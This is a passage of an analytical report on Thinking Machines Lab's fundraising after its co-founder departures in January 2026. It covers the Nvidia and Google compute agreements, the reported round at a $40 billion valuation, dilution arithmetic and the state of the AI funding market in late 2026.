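OpenAI's later history is a better test of how investors react to losing founders and senior researchers. Sutskever, a co-founder, left in May 2024, and Murati and Zoph resigned that September. About a week later, investors put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The company has since become far more valuable. In *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Tens of Billions at Valuation Around $750 Billion*, Muppidi and Roof describe $750 billion as 50% above the valuation in its October 2025 share sale, which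 implies about $500 billion for that sale. By 2024, though, OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, billions of dollars in revenue and Microsoft's support, so an investor could lose confidence in several of its executives and still want to own part of ChatGPT. Thinking Machines had nothing comparable in January 2026.

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 other people. Kyle Kosic left in 2024, and Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin left in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the company's valuation rose from about $51 billion, Fortune's latest figure in February 2025, to a reported $230 billion in January 2026, when investors put in $20 billion.

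xAI changed considerably between these figures. In March 2025 Musk merged it with X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a deal that valued X at $33 billion. The company also raised billions of dollars, released several versions of its Grok models and built enormous data centres. Investors who bought shares in January were paying for all of this, and for Musk's ability to raise more money.

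Most of the xAI departures that drew attention came too late to show how much founders matter to investors. Greg Yang, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left or stepped back in January and February 2026, which meant half of the 12 co-founders had gone. By then Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was buying xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so outside investors did not set that price, and xAI has had no separate valuation since. xAI also had data centres that kept their value regardless of who left. The business, now called SpaceXAI, has leased out spare capacity at the supercomputer it built, according to Semafor.

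All three companies later raised money, so losing a founder doesn't necessarily stop an AI company from raising more. Nobody knows what investors would have paid if everyone had stayed, so the losses may still have done harm. The three companies are also among the most famous in the industry. Companies that lose value tend to avoid selling shares at a lower price, so their decline may never show up in a reported valuation. FutureSearch's 80% range for SSI's reported valuation at the end of 2027 is $31 billion to $110 billion, which leaves very little room for a fall.

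Each company also kept, or quickly got back, the person investors most associated with it (Sutskever, Altman or Musk). Thinking Machines kept Murati, so its investors had some reason to expect that it could raise money again. They can't learn much from the three cases about what would happen if she left too.

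## Funding after January 2026

Thinking Machines got new funding sooner than coverage in January had suggested it would. On 10 March 2026, eight weeks after Murati fired Zoph, Nvidia announced that it had invested in the company again, alongside an agreement for a very large number of Nvidia chips. By September, Nvidia was also expected to supply about half of a new funding round at a $40 billion valuation.

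### The agreement with Nvidia

Thinking Machines Lab (2026) and Nvidia published the same short announcement, which includes one sentence saying that Nvidia "has also made a significant investment" in the company. Thinking Machines will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, to train its models and run its services. It aims to start in early 2027, so it trained both generations of its Inkling models without these systems. The two companies will also design training and serving systems together for Nvidia's chips.

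The gigawatt refers to the electricity the chips use, which Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026) compares to the needs of 750,000 homes. Only the largest AI laboratories had come near that level, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026). Thinking Machines had about 120 employees.

The announcement gives no price. The Financial Times valued the chip supply at tens of billions of dollars, according to The Next Web (2026). That would be at least $20 billion, ten times what Thinking Machines raised in its seed round.

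It is also unclear who will pay for the hardware up front. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that the start-up will purchase billions of dollars' worth from Nvidia, but the announcement only uses the word "deploy", and Axios writes that the company has "committed to use" a gigawatt. Thinking Machines could not afford to buy a gigawatt of hardware, so it would probably have to rent most of it. Renting would let it pay month by month while the owner of the data centre borrows to build it, whereas a buyer has to find most of the money before the chips arrive.

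Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab both announced Nvidia's investment, and the start-up's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), writes that it advised on "both the partnership and the investment". But both companies declined to tell Axios how big the stake was, and neither has published the valuation. Other investors therefore learned that Nvidia still wanted to own part of the company after the January departures, but not what Nvidia thought the company was worth.

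A convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at the next funding round, is a common way to invest without agreeing on a price. If Nvidia used one in March, some of its half of the new round could be money it had already paid, and the company would be getting less new cash than the round's total. No report mentions a note, so this is only a guess.

The Nvidia deal gave Thinking Machines a place in the queue for scarce hardware and some good news after two bad months. Axios read the deal's size as a sign that Murati meant to compete with the biggest laboratories and not just build tools for other companies' models, which partly answered the complaints about strategy. Nvidia gained shares, a large customer and a laboratory that will design its systems around Nvidia's chips, making it harder for Thinking Machines to switch suppliers later. AMD, a rival chipmaker that had also invested in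 the seed round, was not part of the announcement.

### The agreement with Google

Thinking Machines also needed computing power before 2027. On 22 April, Google Cloud (2026) announced that the start-up, a customer since 2025, would rent more computing power from it. The rented machines use Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation before Vera Rubin, and Thinking Machines was one of the first Google customers to use them. In early tests, its models trained and ran twice as fast as on older chips. Most of that gain presumably comes from Nvidia's hardware, though Google credits its own network with moving a model's weights between machines almost instantly, which reinforcement learning requires.

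Google also supplies the databases, storage and scheduling software behind Tinker. Myle Ott, a founding researcher at Thinking Machines, said in the announcement that this let the staff focus on the parts of the system unique to them.

Again, there is no official price. A source told TechCrunch that the agreement was worth "single-digit billions" of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The announcement does not mention any investment by Google, although GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, had bought shares in the seed round. Google benefits mainly from the rent, and Nvidia benefits too because Google has to buy the GB300 systems from it.

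The two agreements almost certainly commit Thinking Machines to spending more than it had raised. The payments will run over several years, and nobody outside the companies knows how easily Thinking Machines could cancel. Still, the agreements made its need for cash much more urgent. With a gigawatt of chips due in early 2027, Murati can't wait long for a bad market to improve, which gives new investors more bargaining power over the price and her control of the board. Nobody has reported whether they have used it.

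### The talks reported in September

On 3 September 2026 The Information reported that Thinking Machines was negotiating a new round of $1 billion or more, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. It cited one person with knowledge of the fundraising. Accel, one of the seed investors, was expected to lead the round.

The Information then updated the article, raising the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and adding that Nvidia would supply about half. Most other outlets never updated the original figure of $1 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) lists TechCrunch, RuntimeWire and Tech Funding News among those that published it, and Sunil also gives it. All of them relied on The Information, so the number of articles giving $1 billion is no reason to believe it.

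The correction changes both the size of the round and what it suggests about investor confidence. A $1 billion investment led by Accel would have looked like an ordinary vote of confidence from a venture capital firm, but in the updated version the largest investor is a company that Thinking Machines pays for chips.

Amir Efrati, a reporter at The Information, wrote on X that Andreessen Horowitz, which led the seed round, had told its limited partners about the talks. Limited partners are the institutions and wealthy people whose money a venture capital firm invests. The firm regularly reports to them on how its companies are doing.

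That makes the information more reliable than most of the anonymous remarks from January. Andreessen Horowitz was well placed to know, and a firm that misleads its limited partners risks being sued and losing their money for its next fund. It also had a reason to pass on good news, because a $40 billion valuation would more than triple the paper value of its seed investment, and funds with large paper gains find it easier to raise money. Even if the firm described the talks accurately, the deal could still fall through. As Dina puts it, this was a backer briefing its limited partners, not "a company announcing a round".

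### The reports of 5 and 6 November

The round was in the news again two months later. On 6 November, the Chinese site DoNews reported in an AI-written brief that Thinking Machines had announced the start of a new funding round the day before. The target was $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion. The headline omits the word "start", which makes it sound as though the company had already raised the money. In a Russian article published later the same day, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, Стаценко wrote only that the company was "preparing" to raise it.

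The Russian wording is more believable. American rules discourage companies from publicly advertising private share sales, so a start-up rarely announces the start of one. Thinking Machines' announcement on 5 November was about Inkling 2 Small. DoNews covers Inkling 2 Small and the funding in one paragraph, and the AI model that wrote it may have combined the company's statement about Inkling 2 Small with a press report about the funding. DoNews gives no source for the funding figures.

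The November figures are at the bottom of both ranges from September, when the talks were about $5 billion to $6 billion and a valuation of "at least" $40 billion. Investors may have become less generous over the autumn, or someone may have rounded the figures down.

By early December, neither Thinking Machines nor any of its reported investors appeared to have announced that the round had closed. It could have closed privately, and three months of talks is not very long compared with the seed round. Until the company or an investor confirms the deal, the $40 billion is a price under discussion, as the $50 billion was a year earlier.

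### What the round would mean for shareholders

At the price reported in November, new investors would get about a ninth of the company:

$5 billion ÷ ($40 billion + $5 billion) = 11.1%

The table shows how much the answer depends on which report is right. Every row assumes a pre-money valuation of exactly $40 billion, and every row after the first also assumes that Nvidia provides half the money.

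| Amount raised | Post-money valuation | Share of the company sold | Nvidia's part of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (first report) | $41 billion | 2.4% | Not mentioned |
| $5 billion | $45 billion | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| $6 billion | $46 billion | 13.0% | 6.5% |

A share would cost about 3.3 times what the seed investors paid ($40 billion ÷ $12 billion). A $50 million seed investment would be worth about $167 million on paper, and the whole $2 billion would be worth about $6.7 billion. Issuing new shares would reduce the seed investors' combined stake from 16.7% to 14.8%. The stake would shrink a little further if Nvidia's March investment and grants to staff also added shares.

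These results are very good for investors who were supposedly rattled in January. Murati had hoped for a $50 billion valuation, but nobody ever invested at that price, so falling short of it would not erase any gain for the seed investors. If the round closes, anyone who had sold at the seed price after the all-hands would have missed a gain.

New investors would be taking a bigger risk. Thinking Machines' annual revenue is running at a little over $100 million, so a $40 billion valuation is up to 400 times revenue, which Sunil calls "an extraordinarily high revenue multiple". OpenAI ended September with $50 billion in annualised revenue, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At the reported $1.25 trillion valuation, OpenAI's investors were paying 25 times revenue. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Thinking Machines, because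 a small company can grow much faster than a large one. But its revenue would have to grow to 16 times its current level, with no increase in its valuation, to match OpenAI's multiple.

New investors may be somewhat less optimistic than a $40 billion valuation implies, since they would probably receive a liquidation preference like the one Butler described for the seed round. If every investor had a standard preference and all ranked equally, the new investors would recover their $5 billion in any sale for more than about $7 billion plus whatever Nvidia invested in March. They could therefore agree to the valuation even if they thought the company would sell for much less.

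### Nvidia's money as evidence of confidence

After the March announcement, TBPN Digest's *Nvidia invests in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, raised the question of whether Nvidia's capital simply flows back to Nvidia. The new round would make the question more serious because the amounts are larger.

Suppose Nvidia invests $2.5 billion and Thinking Machines spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gets its cash back as sales and keeps 5.6% of the company. If the chips cost Nvidia 30 cents to make per dollar of sales, roughly in line with its recent profit margins, the shares have effectively cost it $750 million. An outside investor who paid $750 million for 5.6% would be valuing Thinking Machines at $13.5 billion, only slightly more than the seed investors did. Nvidia could therefore accept a $40 billion valuation without believing the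 company is worth that much.

This is the extreme case, because Thinking Machines will spend some of the money on salaries, buildings and electricity, and might have bought many of the same chips without Nvidia's help. Nvidia can also fairly reply that it doesn't need to pay anyone to be its customer. As long as chips are scarce, it could sell the ones meant for Thinking Machines to someone else at the same price. Its $2.5 billion would then be a real cost, and investing it would only make sense if Nvidia expected the shares to do well.

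That reply depends on the shortage lasting. Nvidia's biggest customers include Google and Amazon, which also design their own chips, so Nvidia has a long-term interest in keeping many smaller laboratories in business and may be willing to overpay a little to do so. Its investment is still some evidence of confidence, because its engineers are to work closely with the start-up's and would notice if the remaining staff weren't up to the job. But the investment is much better evidence that Nvidia thinks Thinking Machines will survive and keep using chips than that the company is worth $40 billion.

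The other investors' half of the round is more informative than Nvidia's. They would put in $2.5 billion to $3 billion, more than the entire seed round, at 3.3 times the seed price. Accel, which does not sell chips, would negotiate the price as lead investor.

However, Accel already owns part of the company. An existing investor can report a gain on its old shares when the price rises, whoever pays it, so venture capitalists generally trust a price more when a new investor has set it. But existing investors also know more about the company than any other outsiders. Accel has seen how Thinking Machines coped with losing four co-founders, and would be risking new cash at a much higher price than it paid before. This is the strongest evidence so far that the investors' worries in January did not last. It would be stronger if a large new investor had also joined, but none of the reports names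 one.

### The funding market in late 2026

Thinking Machines sought this money in a difficult autumn. AI shares fell sharply in early October after a report that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than believed, according to a SiliconANGLE headline that Deutscher links to. Technology shares fell again in November.

Private investors also became more cautious. OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by the end of October it had secured only about $11 billion, at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Wanted $30BN. It Got $11BN* (2026) from Ghosts in the Machine, a daily news briefing that relays The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. The briefing attributes large institutions' waning interest to weak results at Google, Amazon and Intel. OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion and turned to wealthy individuals and family offices, which manage rich families'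 money. According to Deutscher, the $11 billion arrived on 6 November, the same day as the reports about Thinking Machines, and up to $9 billion more could follow.

Raising $11 billion was a disappointment only by the standards of OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion as recently as March. It was more than twice what Thinking Machines wanted. But investors made OpenAI accept a price 11% lower than it had asked for, even though it has hundreds of times Thinking Machines' revenue, so they are unlikely to have offered Murati easier terms.

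Anthropic's planned stock market listing is another source of competition for investors' money. The company hopes for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Several of its own investors reportedly consider that unrealistic, and one suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. Once Anthropic lists, funds that want to invest in an AI laboratory will be able to buy shares in a company whose quarterly revenue has grown more than twelvefold in a year, and sell them whenever they like. Thinking Machines doesn't have comparable revenue, and its shares are harder to sell. The listing could also make Anthropic's job offers more attractive.

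Meta, which has hired more of the founding team than anyone else, is also under some financial pressure. Ghosts in the Machine reports that the credit rating agency S&P changed its outlook for the company to negative and expects it to spend $39 billion more than it brings in this year, and $71 billion more next year. This probably won't give Murati much relief from Meta's recruiting, because even extravagant pay for a few researchers is tiny compared with what Meta spends on data centres.

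Young laboratories could still raise money from venture capital firms. In October, Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The research company was founded in late 2025 and wants to train AI with less data and computing power. In early December, after the November fall in shares, Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI and has hired 43 people. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news aggregator, credits the Financial Times with the story and describes the investment as a seed round led by Radical Ventures.

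Investors were evidently still willing to fund well-known researchers who had very little to sell, much as they had been when Murati raised her own seed round. But even if Nvidia provides half of the $5 billion Thinking Machines is seeking, the company needs $2.5 billion from other investors, about twice what Dean raised. Those investors can also now judge the company by its revenue.
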